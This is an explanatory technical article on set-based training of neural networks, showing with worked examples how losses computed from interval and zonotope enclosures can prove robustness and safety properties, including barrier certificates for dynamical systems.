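# Set-based training with sound loss functions: when a zero loss proves a property of a neural network

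## Why can an ordinary training loss not prove a property?

Set-based training trains a neural network on whole regions of inputs instead of single examples. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Training changes these numbers step by step to lower a loss, which measures how far the network is from doing what its designers want. Ordinary training computes the loss from the network's outputs on a list of samples, while set-based training computes it from guaranteed bounds on every output that a region of inputs can produce. A set-based loss is called sound if a value of zero proves that the network behaves as required throughout the region.

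The method uses tools from reachability analysis, which computes all the states a moving system can reach. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) uses the method to train classifiers that tolerate small disturbances of their input. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) applies it to barrier certificates, which are functions that prove that a system such as a vehicle or a robot arm never enters an unsafe state. In this version, the training run itself produces the proof.

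### A spike between the samples

Here, a property is a statement about a network's outputs that must hold for every input in a given set. The most studied property is robustness. An image classifier is robust around a picture if it gives the same label to every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small amount ε. In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues write this as a formula that begins "for all x′". An ordinary training loss cannot prove it because there are infinitely many such pictures x′ around even one original, and a loss computed from samples covers only finitely many of them.

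A network with one input and three hidden neurons is enough to show the gap:

f(x) = 20·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 40·ReLU(x − 0.45) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. Let the property be that the network's output f(x) is at most 0.5 for every input x from 0 to 1. An obvious training loss adds up max(0, f(x) − 0.5), the amount by which the output exceeds 0.5, over the samples.

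Suppose the eleven samples are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Up to 0.4, all three neurons are off and the output is 0. At 0.5, the output is 20·0.1 − 40·0.05 = 0. Beyond 0.5, all three neurons are on, their slopes of 20, −40 and 20 cancel, and the output stays at 0. The loss and its gradient are therefore both zero, so training makes no further corrections. But at x = 0.45 only the first neuron is on, and the output is 20·0.05 = 1, twice the permitted value. This is the peak of a triangular spike that lies between the samples at 0.4 and 0.5.

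A finer grid would catch this spike, but three neurons with steeper weights can fit a spike of height 1 into a gap of any width. Random sampling has a milder form of the same weakness. The output exceeds 0.5 for x between 0.425 and 0.475, which is 5% of the range, so a hundred random points all miss the violation with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Sampling will therefore probably find this violation, but it cannot prove that a network has none. Deliberate search does better than random points but can also fail. An algorithm that climbs the gradient from x = 0.2 or x = 0.8 starts where the output is flat, so the gradient gives it no direction to move in. Adversarial attacks search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and Koller and colleagues point out that a network can withstand one kind of attack and still fail against another.

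*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an entrant called SobolBox that spreads points evenly over the input region, refines the most promising ones by optimisation, and reports that the property holds if the resulting range of outputs contains no violation. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They are unsound because the range covers only outputs that the tool has computed, and the true range may be wider.

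Samples can help prove a property if there is also a bound on how fast the output changes. The spike has slope 20, and no point between 0 and 1 lies more than 0.05 from a sample, so the output cannot exceed 0 + 20·0.05 = 1 anywhere in that range. Lin and colleagues mention verification methods of this kind, which rely on the network's Lipschitz constant (its steepest slope). But a bound on the steepest slope is itself a claim about all inputs, so it needs its own proof. The number of grid points also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A spacing of 0.1 takes 11 points for one input and about 214 million for eight.

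### Bounding all outputs at once

An enclosure is a computed set guaranteed to contain every output that can occur, and usually some that cannot. If the whole enclosure satisfies the property, then so does the network. Including extra outputs is a safe error because it cannot cause a violation to be missed, whereas sampling can miss outputs that violate the property.

The simplest enclosure is an interval, a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. To propagate an interval through a network, one bounds each neuron in turn. In the example x lies in [0, 1], so the three neurons receive values in [−0.4, 0.6], [−0.45, 0.55] and [−0.5, 0.5]. ReLU cuts these to [0, 0.6], [0, 0.55] and [0, 0.5]. The largest output these bounds allow combines the upper bounds of the first and third neurons with the lower bound of the second, which gives 20·0.6 − 40·0 + 20·0.5 = 22. The smallest uses the opposite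 bounds, which gives −40·0.55 = −22. The output enclosure is therefore [−22, 22], and a loss that penalises its upper bound instead of the samples equals max(0, 22 − 0.5) = 21.5.

This loss at least indicates that something may be wrong, but it is very pessimistic, since the true outputs range from 0 to 1. An output of 22 would require x = 1 for the first and third neurons and x ≤ 0.45 for the second. No single input meets both conditions, but interval arithmetic treats the neurons as if they could vary independently.

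Lin and colleagues illustrate the same defect with a system that rotates a small box by 45 degrees at every step. The true set keeps its size, but an upright box drawn around it has to be wider by a factor of √2 each time, so after ten steps the interval bounds are 32 times too wide. They attribute much of this widening in neural networks to weights of mixed sign, like the 20, −40 and 20 here. If all weights were positive, every neuron would rise with every input, and the corners of the input box would give the exact output range. But such a network could not form a spike, or any other curve that rises and then falls. Lin and colleagues therefore penalise negative weights during training rather than forbid them. They report a large gain in verifiability with a small drop in accuracy and robustness, up to a point where the drop becomes prohibitive.

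We can tighten the bound without changing the network by splitting the input set into pieces, enclosing the output for each piece, and taking the worst bound. Cutting [0, 1] in the middle gives outputs in [−2, 2] for the left half and [−20, 20] for the right half, so the upper bound falls from 22 to 20. With ten equal pieces it falls to 4, with a hundred to 1.2, and with a thousand to 1.02. It can never fall below 1, because the output at x = 0.45 is 1 and the enclosure for the piece containing that point must include it. The loss therefore never falls below 0.5, which is correct because the property is false. With a hundred pieces, the enclosures prove that it is false, because the output on the piece from 0.45 to 0.46 lies in [0.6, 1.2], and that whole interval is above the limit.

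The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs when every input's range is split. Dividing each range into ten gives ten pieces for one input and a hundred million for eight. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, say that splitting reduces the excess but usually scales badly with the dimension of the problem. One can instead split at the neurons, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases, so that the network is exactly linear once every neuron's state is fixed. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, state that the exact set of outputs can consist of up to 2ᵛ convex pieces for a network with v neurons.

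### Zonotopes

A better-shaped enclosure needs fewer pieces. Most of the work on set-based training uses zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c, which is a point with n coordinates, and a generator matrix G with n rows and q columns. It consists of all points

c + Gβ, where each of the q factors in β ranges over [−1, 1].

Each column of G is a line segment, and the zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at the centre and moving along every segment by any amount in either direction. An ordinary box is the special case in which each segment is parallel to a coordinate axis. Zonotopes are useful because, unlike intervals, they can represent coordinates that move together when a factor they share changes.

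Two operations on zonotopes take little compute. The first is an affine map. Multiplying by a weight matrix W and adding a bias b turns the zonotope with centre c and generators G into the one with centre Wc + b and generators WG. This map is exact, so a zonotope goes through the rotation of Lin and colleagues without growing. The second operation is computing bounds. Summing the absolute values in each row of G gives the half-width, in that coordinate, of the interval hull, which is the smallest box around the zonotope.

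The right half of the example shows what the shared factor is worth. For x in [0.5, 1], write x = 0.75 + 0.25β. All three neurons are on, so ReLU changes nothing, and their values are

0.35 + 0.25β, 0.30 + 0.25β and 0.25 + 0.25β.

The output layer multiplies these by 20, −40 and 20. The centre becomes 7 − 12 + 5 = 0 and the generator 5 − 10 + 5 = 0. The zonotope is now the single point 0, which is the true output on this half. Intervals gave [−20, 20] for the same half because they kept each neuron's range but dropped the β that the neurons share.

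A neuron that can be either on or off is harder to handle because ReLU has a kink at zero. The image of a zonotope under a kinked or curved function is generally not a zonotope, so it must be enclosed in one. Ladner and Althoff describe a six-step procedure that runs separately for each neuron. For the first neuron of the example, where x = 0.5 + 0.5β covers the range [0, 1], the steps are as follows.

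1. Project the zonotope onto the neuron's own coordinate: 0.1 + 0.5β.
2. Read off its bounds, l = −0.4 and u = 0.6.
3. Approximate ReLU between these bounds by a straight line through the origin. Its slope is (ReLU(u) − ReLU(l)) / (u − l) = 0.6.
4. Bound the error of the line. The difference ReLU(z) − 0.6z is smallest at z = 0, where it is 0, and largest at both ends, where it is 0.24.
5. Evaluate the line over the zonotope: 0.06 + 0.3β.
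6. Add the error interval [0, 0.24]. This moves the centre up by 0.12 and appends a new generator of length 0.12 with a factor of its own: 0.18 + 0.3β + 0.12β₁.

The straight line and its slope come from Koller and colleagues. Ladner and Althoff instead fit a polynomial by regression, and for curved activation functions they bound the error by testing many points and adding a safety allowance. This is too slow for training, which repeats the enclosure at every update and differentiates through it. Koller and colleagues therefore derived formulas that need only a few points. For ReLU, the extreme errors can occur only at l, u and 0. For the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped activation function, they can occur only at l and u or where the curve runs parallel to the line, and a closed formula gives those parallel points too.

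The other two neurons of the example come out as 0.15125 + 0.275β + 0.12375β₂ and 0.125 + 0.25β + 0.125β₃. With the output weights applied, the result is

0.05 + 0·β + 2.4β₁ − 4.95β₂ + 2.5β₃,

and its interval hull is [−9.8, 9.9]. The loss drops from 21.5 to 9.4. The shared factor β has cancelled completely, just as it did on the right half alone, and all the remaining width comes from the three error generators. A zonotope is not tighter at every point along the way, though. The enclosure of the first neuron reaches down to −0.24, a value that ReLU can never produce and that the plain interval [0, 0.6] excludes.

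Splitting and zonotopes work well together, because a smaller piece leaves fewer neurons undecided between on and off, and the error generators of the others vanish. For the same network, the upper bounds on the output are:

| Equal pieces of [0, 1] | Bound from intervals | Bound from zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1 |

If the property had been "the output is at most 1.5", which is true of this network, ten zonotopes would have been enough to prove it, but ten intervals would not.

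The same method works layer by layer in larger networks, with the enclosure of one layer's outputs serving as the input set of the next. Linear layers apply the exact affine map, and activation layers go through the six steps. Each nonlinear layer adds errors, and Koller and colleagues note that these accumulate in large networks, so enclosures become less precise with depth even when they are zonotopes. Kochdumper and colleagues reduce this imprecision by approximating each neuron with a quadratic curve instead of a line. The resulting sets, polynomial zonotopes, can be non-convex, so they can closely fit outputs that no convex set can, but their description grows with every layer and needs regular simplification.

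### The cost of checking afterwards

Verification usually happens after training. A verifier receives a finished network and one property, and it searches for a proof or a counterexample, either by passing the problem to a general-purpose solver or by computing enclosures and splitting the problem until every piece is settled. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-hard, and splitting takes exponential time in the worst case. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem" in their report on the 2026 competition. The benchmarks there comprised 3,618 questions, with time limits totaling 147.5 hours per tool. Eighteen of the questions concerned an image classifier with 138 million parameters and had an average time limit of 20 minutes each. In the train-and-check cycle that Kranzlmüller and colleagues want to replace, a counterexample leads to more training on samples,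 and the verifier then has to start again because the network has changed.

The enclosure can also be used during training. Its upper bound is an ordinary formula in the weights, so gradient descent can lower it like any other loss. In the interval calculation above, the bound of 22 is 0.6 times the first output weight plus 0.5 times the third. A gradient step on the loss of 21.5 therefore reduces both weights. This also lowers the spike, whose height is 0.05 times the first weight, whereas the eleven samples gave no gradient. Koller and colleagues use this method to keep a classifier's output enclosures small, so that a fast verifier can succeed afterwards without splitting. Kranzlmüller and colleagues skip the later verification step and train until the bounds themselves satisfy the property.

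## When does a zero loss prove the property?

A training loss can verify a property if it penalises guaranteed bounds and covers every input to which the property applies. Suppose the property consists of several inequalities that must all hold. Inequality j requires gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every input x in a set Xⱼ, where gⱼ(x) is a quantity that depends on the network, such as its output minus an upper limit. Lower limits fit the same form, because "the output is at least 3" means that 3 minus the output is at most 0. Some inequalities may be strict, with < in place of ≤.

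### Building a sound loss

The loss takes three steps to build:

1. Cover each set Xⱼ with pieces, so that every x in Xⱼ lies in at least one of them.
2. On each piece i, compute an enclosure of gⱼ and take its upper bound uⱼᵢ.
3. Add up the terms max(0, uⱼᵢ + ε) over all pieces and all inequalities. The margin ε is 0 for an ordinary inequality and a small positive number for a strict one.

Each summand in step 3 is a hinge term. It is zero when the bound satisfies the inequality with the margin included, and otherwise it is proportional to the violation.

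If the sum is zero, the property holds. No hinge term can be negative, so a sum of zero means that every term is zero, and therefore uⱼᵢ ≤ −ε on every piece. Any input x in any set Xⱼ lies in some piece i, and the enclosure for that piece contains gⱼ(x), so gⱼ(x) ≤ uⱼᵢ ≤ −ε. Inequality j therefore holds, and it is strict wherever ε is positive. Kranzlmüller and colleagues use the same argument to prove that their loss for barrier certificates is sound. They add a margin only to the two strict conditions, since the third allows equality.

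The proof fails if any one of its conditions is missing, as the spike network from the previous section shows. That network outputs 1 at x = 0.45, which violates the property "at most 0.5".

A loss that penalises the wrong end of the enclosure can be zero without proving the property. A single interval over all inputs gives [−22, 22], and a hinge term on the lower bound would be max(0, −22 − 0.5) = 0. The loss can also miss a violation if the pieces don't cover every input. Zonotopes give an output of exactly 0 on [0, 0.4] and on [0.5, 1], so a loss over these two pieces is zero even though there is a spike between them. Without the hinge, pieces whose bounds are below the limit can offset pieces whose bounds exceed it. With ten equal pieces, the zonotope bound is 0.5 above the limit on one piece and 0.5 below it on the other nine, so the plain sum is −4.

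The margin matters when the property is a strict inequality and the bound equals its limit. Suppose the property is instead that the output is less than 1. Ten zonotopes give an upper bound of exactly 1, so a hinge term without a margin is zero, yet the output at x = 0.45 equals 1 and violates the property. The same problem appears in the introductory example of *ART* (abstraction refinement-guided training; Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). The network scores two actions for a car, "report" and "ignore", and the first score y₁ must exceed the second score y₂. The penalty is the distance from (y₁, y₂) to the region where the property holds, max(0, (y₂ − y₁)/√2). It is zero when the scores tie, although a tie violates the property. Adding a small margin to y₂ − y₁ fixes this.

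ART also accepts properties that contain "or". It takes the larger distance for two conditions joined by "and", and the smaller distance for two joined by "or". The smaller of two non-negative numbers is zero only if at least one of them is zero, so a zero loss still implies the property. A zero loss also implies the property when the terms have positive weights, because a weighted sum of non-negative terms is then zero only if every term is zero.

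A false property always gives a positive loss, because every enclosure contains the violating output. But a true property can also give a positive loss if the enclosure contains outputs that the network never produces, so a positive loss does not disprove the property. For example, the property "at most 1.5" is true of the spike network, but a single zonotope over all inputs gives a loss of 8.4, while ten zonotopes give a loss of zero.

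### Thresholds other than zero

Zero is a convention that suits hinge terms. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy, which never reaches zero but has a threshold of its own. The network gives each class k a score yₖ, and the class with the highest score wins. The cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities

pₖ = exp(yₖ) / (sum of exp over all scores)

and equals −ln p for the correct class. The other exponentials are always positive, so this probability stays below 1 and the loss stays above 0.

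To get a worst case over a whole input set, let a be the lower bound on the score of the correct class and bₖ the upper bound on the score of each wrong class k. Lowering the correct score or raising a wrong one always increases the cross-entropy, so no input in the set can have a loss greater than

W = ln(1 + Σ exp(bₖ − a)), summed over the wrong classes.

Suppose W < ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Then 1 + Σ exp(bₖ − a) < 2, so the sum is below 1. All its terms are positive, so each is also below 1, which means bₖ < a for every wrong class. The correct class's lowest possible score is therefore higher than any other class's highest possible score, and the network classifies every input in the set correctly. Interval bound propagation (IBP), one of the methods Koller and colleagues compare with their own, trains on the worst case within interval bounds.

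With two classes, W < ln 2 holds exactly when the bounds prove the classification. With more classes, this condition is stricter than necessary. For example, if nine wrong classes each have an upper bound one unit below a, the bounds prove the classification, but W = ln(1 + 9·0.368) ≈ 1.46, which exceeds ln 2. A verifier therefore compares the bounds directly instead of checking the loss.

The threshold applies to each input set separately, whereas training programs usually report an average over many sets. If 99 sets have W = 0.01 and one has W = 4, the average is 0.05, far below ln 2, but the bounds leave one set unproven. An average of m over N sets only guarantees that no single loss exceeds N·m, so it proves the property for every set only if m is below ln 2 / N, or about 0.00007 for ten thousand sets. With a larger average, the share of unproven sets is still at most m / ln 2, which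 is 7% in the example.

Hinge terms avoid this problem because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. If every term has a margin ε, a total below ε is also enough to prove the property, because each term then satisfies u + ε < ε and hence u < 0.

### Gradients through an enclosure

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. In set-based training, the loss depends on the weights through the enclosure, so the chain rule must be applied backwards through each step that built the enclosure. For a single output, the derivative of a zonotope's upper bound is 1 with respect to the centre and +1 or −1 with respect to each generator, depending on the generator's sign. A linear layer passes these derivatives back by multiplying them with the transposed weight matrix, as in ordinary training.

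Activation layers are harder to differentiate because the line and the error term that replace ReLU both depend on the neuron's bounds l and u, which depend on the weights of earlier layers. Koller and colleagues so apply the product rule, which gives one term for the line's slope and others for the two ends of the error interval. For a ReLU neuron that can be either on or off, the error generator has length −lu / (2(u − l)). The first neuron of the spike network has l = −0.4 and u = 0.6, so its error generator has length 0.12. If its bias rises by 0.1, the bounds become −0.3 and 0.7 and the length falls to 0.105. If the bias rises by 0.4, the neuron is always on and the error disappears. Training can thus tighten an enclosure by moving neurons' input intervals away from the kink at zero, an effect with no counterpart in sample-based training.

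The spike network also illustrates a complication. Its single zonotope over [0, 1] was

0.05 + 0·β + 2.4β₁ − 4.95β₂ + 2.5β₃,

with an upper bound of 9.9. The coefficient of β is exactly 0, where the absolute value has a kink and no derivative. Software typically uses 0 there. The derivatives of the bound with respect to the three output weights 20, −40 and 20 are then 0.3, 0.0275 and 0.25. A gradient step of size 1 on these weights raises the bound slightly, to 9.907, because the shared factor β no longer cancels. At the new weights its coefficient is −0.16, so its absolute value has a proper derivative, and the next step lowers the bound to 9.85. ART accordingly requires its enclosures to be differentiable only "almost everywhere".

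Such missteps can slow training but cannot make the certificate false. The proof above uses the enclosure at the final weights and does not depend on how training found them. A gradient may be approximate or even wrong, as long as the final bounds are sound and were computed for the network that training returns. ART ensures this by checking the loss before each weight update and returning the network immediately if the loss is zero.

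Koller and colleagues show that a training step on a zonotope takes longer than an ordinary step by a factor of q, the number of generators. This number is at most the number of inputs plus the number of neurons in all layers.

### A loss that shrinks enclosures without certifying anything

A loss can use sound enclosures and still have no value that serves as a certificate. Koller and colleagues train their classifiers on

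(1 − τ) · (loss at the centre) + (τ/ε) · (F-radius of the output zonotope).

Here ε is the radius of the disturbance the network should tolerate, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The loss at the centre is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. The F-radius measures the size of a zonotope. It is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the generator matrix, divided by the number of outputs. Koller and colleagues use it because finding the exact volume of a zonotope takes a lot of computation.

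The size of an enclosure alone does not determine whether it crosses the boundary between two classes. Suppose a network has two scores, the first class is correct, and the enclosure of the scores is centred at (1, 0). If the only generator is (2, 2), the scores rise and fall together, so the first always exceeds the second by 1 and the bounds prove the classification. The F-radius is 1.41. If the generator is (0.6, −0.6) instead, the F-radius is only 0.42, but the second score can exceed the first by 0.2. Because the centres are the same, the loss is lower for the second enclosure, even though it crosses the boundary. A loss very close to zero would require both a confident centre and a tiny enclosure, but Koller and colleagues derive no threshold from this and verify the trained network separately.

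Koller and colleagues gain a richer training signal by computing a gradient for every output in the enclosure. IBP computes only one, for the worst output within its bounds, as does SABR, a related method that encloses smaller input boxes to avoid excessive pessimism. The derivative with respect to the centre is (1 − τ) times the usual gradient, and the derivative with respect to the generator matrix G is a positive multiple of G. Together they form another zonotope, the gradient set. The output at c + Gβ therefore receives the centre's gradient plus a positive multiple of Gβ, its offset from the centre. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, this added term pulls every output towards the centre, and pulls harder on those farther away.

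To update a weight matrix, the method multiplies the centre of the gradient set by the centre of the zonotope that entered the layer, does the same with their generators, and adds the results. This gives one number per weight, so the update is still a single step, but all directions of the enclosure contribute to it.

Koller and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and two collections of photographs (CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet). They tried to verify each test image with a single zonotope, without splitting. The figures below are averages over the best three of five runs. Each cell gives the percentage of test images that the verifier proved robust, followed by the percentage that the network classified correctly without any disturbance.

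| Dataset | Radius ε | IBP | SABR | Koller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 95.6 / 97.8 | 92.8 / 97.9 | 95.9 / 98.8 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 46.9 / 72.3 | 12.6 / 81.8 | 39.6 / 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36.8 / 46.5 | 40.0 / 54.2 | 37.8 / 63.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 2.9 / 9.6 | 3.7 / 13.7 | 0.02 / 16.7 |

The set-based loss has the best ordinary accuracy of the three methods on every dataset. But it leads in verified accuracy only on MNIST, by less than the variation between runs. Almost nothing is provable on TinyImageNet. The choice of verifier also affects the ranking. Koller and colleagues take SABR's low verified accuracy on SVHN as a sign that its networks need a stronger verifier, and SABR's developers used one that splits the problem into parts. Such verifiers can take up to 34 hours on MNIST networks, whereas the single-zonotope check took about 30 minutes for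 all 10,000 test images.

A fourth method, TRADES, trains on adversarial attacks instead of enclosures. Its MNIST networks classified 98.4% of the test images correctly under attack, the best result of the four, but the zonotope check could not prove robustness for a single image. Its output enclosures had an average size of 276, compared with 4.8 for IBP and 1.9 for the set-based loss. Although the set-based loss produced smaller enclosures than IBP, the two methods had almost the same verified accuracy on MNIST. Shrinking the enclosures beyond a certain point seems to do little to improve verified accuracy, at least on these digits.

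The weight τ has a similar limit. On MNIST, verified accuracy rose from 89.4% at τ = 0 to 94.0% at τ = 0.1, then fell to 88.9% at τ = 0.3. Setting τ to 0 switches off the size penalty, but the first part of the loss still depends on the enclosure, because the error terms of the activation layers shift the centre of the output zonotope away from the network's output for the undisturbed image. This may explain why accuracy was already high at τ = 0.

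### Training images and whole regions

Even if a sound loss on robustness reached its threshold on every input set, it would prove the network robust only at the training images, whose labels people already know. Each input set is a ball of radius ε around a training image (a box, since each pixel may change by up to ε). An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a ball of radius 0.1 spans at most a fifth of each pixel's range. One ball fills at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸ of the space of possible images, and the balls around all 60,000 training images together fill less than 10⁻⁵⁴³. Most of that space is noise, but a newly written digit will also normally fall outside every ball, because it differs from each training image by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel.

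This is why the table above reports test images. The verifier has to examine the ball around each test image separately, and the resulting percentage is a statistical estimate of how often a proof would succeed on further images of the same kind. One could also run the verifier on each new image once the network is in use, but it could prove only that the network gives the same label throughout the ball, because the correct label is unknown.

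Some training methods cover even less than the balls. SABR encloses only a smaller box inside each ball, so even a perfect loss would leave part of the ball unchecked. On MNIST, Koller and colleagues reached slightly higher verified accuracy with small zonotopes built from adversarial attacks (94.0%) than with the full ball (93.8%). Smaller sets help training because they cause smaller enclosure errors, but a loss on them cannot certify the ball, so the verifier has to use the full ball afterwards.

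For some properties, however, engineers can specify the whole region of inputs in advance. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses 45 neural networks, each of which takes five numbers describing an encounter and scores five possible manoeuvres. One requirement is that the network must advise "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower, whatever the directions of flight. The region this describes contains infinitely many inputs. If the pieces in a sound loss cover that region and the loss is zero, the network meets the requirement for every encounter in it, including those that never occurred in training, so no statistical argument is needed to extend the guarantee to later inputs from the region.

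Even a proven property may be too weak to make a network useful. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, point out that a network can trivially avoid an unsafe region if its last-layer weights are all zero and its constant output lies outside that region. ART therefore trains on the sum of a property loss and an accuracy loss on labelled examples. It stops when the property loss is exactly zero and the accuracy loss is below a limit the user chooses, so the sum doesn't need to reach zero.

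### Splitting the region during training

ART refines its cover of the region while it trains the weights. In each round it halves the pieces with the largest loss, each along one input. It chooses the input by multiplying the derivative of the loss by the width of the piece in that direction, which estimates where a cut will help most. The proof still holds after a split because the two halves together cover the original piece.

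The car example shows the effect. The input region contains objects in front of the car that are stationary or approaching, with a normalised speed v from 0 to 5 and an angle θ from 0.5 to 2.5. The network's two hidden neurons compute ReLU(v + 0.5θ) and ReLU(v − θ). The score for "report" is the first minus the second, and the score for "ignore" is half the first plus the second. Interval bounds over the whole region allow "ignore" to exceed "report" by up to 11.875. Halving each input range gives four pieces, and the largest bound among them is 9.125. The true maximum is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5. The initial network therefore does violate the property, but almost half of the initial penalty comes from the looseness of the bounds. Gradients from this looseness push the weights to correct errors that do not exist, which can reduce accuracy. In this example, Lin and colleagues reached a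 loss of zero after 11 iterations, with 76 pieces.

They then applied ART to the ACAS Xu networks, using linear bounds that are tighter than intervals. Earlier verification had found violations in 36 of the 45 networks. Lin and colleagues trained replacements for all 36 to a property loss of zero, in a little over a minute per network on average. The original training data are not public, so they sampled new inputs and labelled them with the original networks' outputs. The replacements agreed with these labels on 96.1% of the test inputs on average and on 90.4% in the worst case. This "accuracy" measures agreement with faulty networks, so some of the disagreement may be an improvement. To separate the guarantee's effect from such improvements, they also retrained the nine networks that were already safe, where agreement averaged 96.3%.

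Without splitting during training, the success rate fell from 100% to 94.4% for the unsafe networks and to 88.9% for the safe ones, and average agreement was lower in both groups. The modest difference suggests that most ACAS Xu properties can be proved with fairly coarse enclosures. Training on points did much worse. On eight representative networks, Lin and colleagues computed the same loss, the distance to the property, on 5,000 sampled inputs in one experiment and on counterexamples from an external verifier in another. Both versions failed to establish the properties in most cases, and training on counterexamples stopped improving the results after 20 passes.

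In a second test, the total loss stuck at a local minimum above zero. The network predicts from six numbers whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and each of the 500 properties requires a safety margin around a data point. An existing network satisfied 328 properties, with 99.9% accuracy. The network that Lin and colleagues trained with ART satisfied 481, with 96.8% accuracy. The positive total loss did not invalidate the 481 proofs, because the loss is a sum over properties and pieces. If all the terms for one property are zero, that property holds regardless of the other terms.

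### Exact images of non-convex sets

The implication holds in only one direction because an enclosure can contain outputs that the network never produces. If a safe network's enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, the loss stays positive and training changes the network even though it is already safe. Chung and Kousik avoid this by computing the exact set of outputs. Their method also accepts nonconvex input sets and unsafe regions, such as an L-shaped room, which a single ordinary zonotope can only enclose loosely.

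A hybrid zonotope has a centre and generators like an ordinary zonotope, but some of its factors can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations tie the factors together. Each combination of the two-valued factors selects one convex piece, and the whole set is the union of these pieces. The graph of ReLU has two straight branches, so one two-valued factor per neuron is enough to represent it exactly over a bounded range. Every neuron adds four ordinary generators, one two-valued generator and three equations. The description therefore grows in proportion to the number of neurons, although the number of convex pieces can double with each neuron.

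The network is safe if its output set does not meet the unsafe region. A mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers, can check this. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the two sets do not meet. But a yes-or-no answer provides no direction for gradient descent, so Chung and Kousik introduce a scaling factor r that shrinks or enlarges the input set. They compute r*, the smallest factor at which the outputs touch the unsafe region, and define the loss as 1 − r*.

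If r* is 0.8, even an input set shrunk to 80% leads to unsafe outputs, and the loss is 0.2. If r* is 1.1, the input set would have to grow by 10% before its outputs touched the unsafe region, and the loss is −0.1. At a loss of exactly zero, the outputs touch the unsafe region, so proving safety requires a negative loss. Because the output set is exact, the loss is negative if and only if the network is safe.

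This exact loss is of little use for training because the solution of a mixed-integer program often stays the same when the weights change slightly and then jumps, so its gradient is zero or does not exist. Chung and Kousik therefore differentiate an easier problem, in which the two-valued factors can take any value in between and a smoothing term keeps the solution away from the constraint boundaries. When the smoothing is weak enough, the optimal r of this problem is at most the true r*, so a negative value of the substitute loss would also be a proof, though this test could miss some safe networks. In practice, they use stronger smoothing because it works better, and networks often become safe long before the substitute loss turns negative. They therefore run the exact mixed-integer check after every five iterations and stop when it succeeds.

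The proof thus comes from a separate solver, as in the train-and-check cycle, but the training signal differs. Methods that train on individual counterexamples can get trapped in what Chung and Kousik call a "whack-a-mole" problem, where repairing some points breaks others. Their own method computes its gradient from the entire output set. This gradient guides training, and the exact check can reject any network that still violates the property.

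In Chung and Kousik's main experiment, networks with two inputs and two outputs were trained to keep the image of one square out of another. They chose convex sets so that they could compare the method with an earlier one by the same group. The earlier method took 1,598 seconds for 20 neurons and timed out at 30, while the new one took 0.1 seconds for 20 neurons and 48 seconds for 240. They ran each case only once. The mixed-integer check has exponential worst-case time, but it took only 0.3 seconds for a single layer of 240 neurons and 1.4 seconds for three layers of 80. Computing the gradient took 98% of the training time at 240 neurons because it requires inverting large matrices. When the layer grew from 120 to 240 neurons, each iteration took ten times as long.

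Two further experiments concern control. In the first, a network steers a simple system with a position and a velocity, and the property is that a state in a non-convex region is still in that region one time step later. If this holds for every state in the region, a system that starts there will be there at every later time step. Training succeeded after 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds, with a controller of only three hidden neurons, but it was very sensitive to its settings. For example, scaling all nine factors of the input set instead of five made the set empty for every r below 1, so the gradient carried no useful information.

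In the second experiment, a network chooses the manoeuvre with which a drifting car slides into a parking space between obstacles. The car's true motion has no known formula, so another network predicts it. Chung and Kousik enlarge the obstacles by the largest prediction error, and the exact check then proves that the predicted path stays clear of the enlarged obstacles. But they estimate the largest error from sampled manoeuvres, so the proof holds for the real car only if no unsampled manoeuvre has a larger error.

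## How is the safety of a dynamical system written as a set-based loss?

A sound loss consists of inequalities that must hold at single inputs, but the safety of a dynamical system concerns whole paths through time. A dynamical system is a rule dx/dt = f(x). The state x is a list of n numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and f(x) gives the rate at which each number changes. A trajectory is a path x(t) that follows this rule. The state space, in which the system operates, contains an initial set and an unsafe set. The system is safe if no trajectory that starts in the initial set ever reaches the unsafe set. Checking this directly would require following infinitely many trajectories for an unlimited time.

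One way to avoid this is to find a set of states that contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and that no trajectory can leave. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, points out that checking such a set still means computing which states are reachable from it. A barrier certificate removes the need for this computation. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, and the set consists of the states where B is zero or negative. Whether a trajectory can leave the set then depends only on the direction of motion at the set's border, where B is zero.

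### Three conditions that imply safety

Kranzlmüller and colleagues use a neural network as B, with one input for each state variable and a single output. B must be differentiable and satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) > 0 for every state x in the unsafe set.
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in the initial set.
- L_f B(x) < 0 for every state x in the state space with B(x) = 0.

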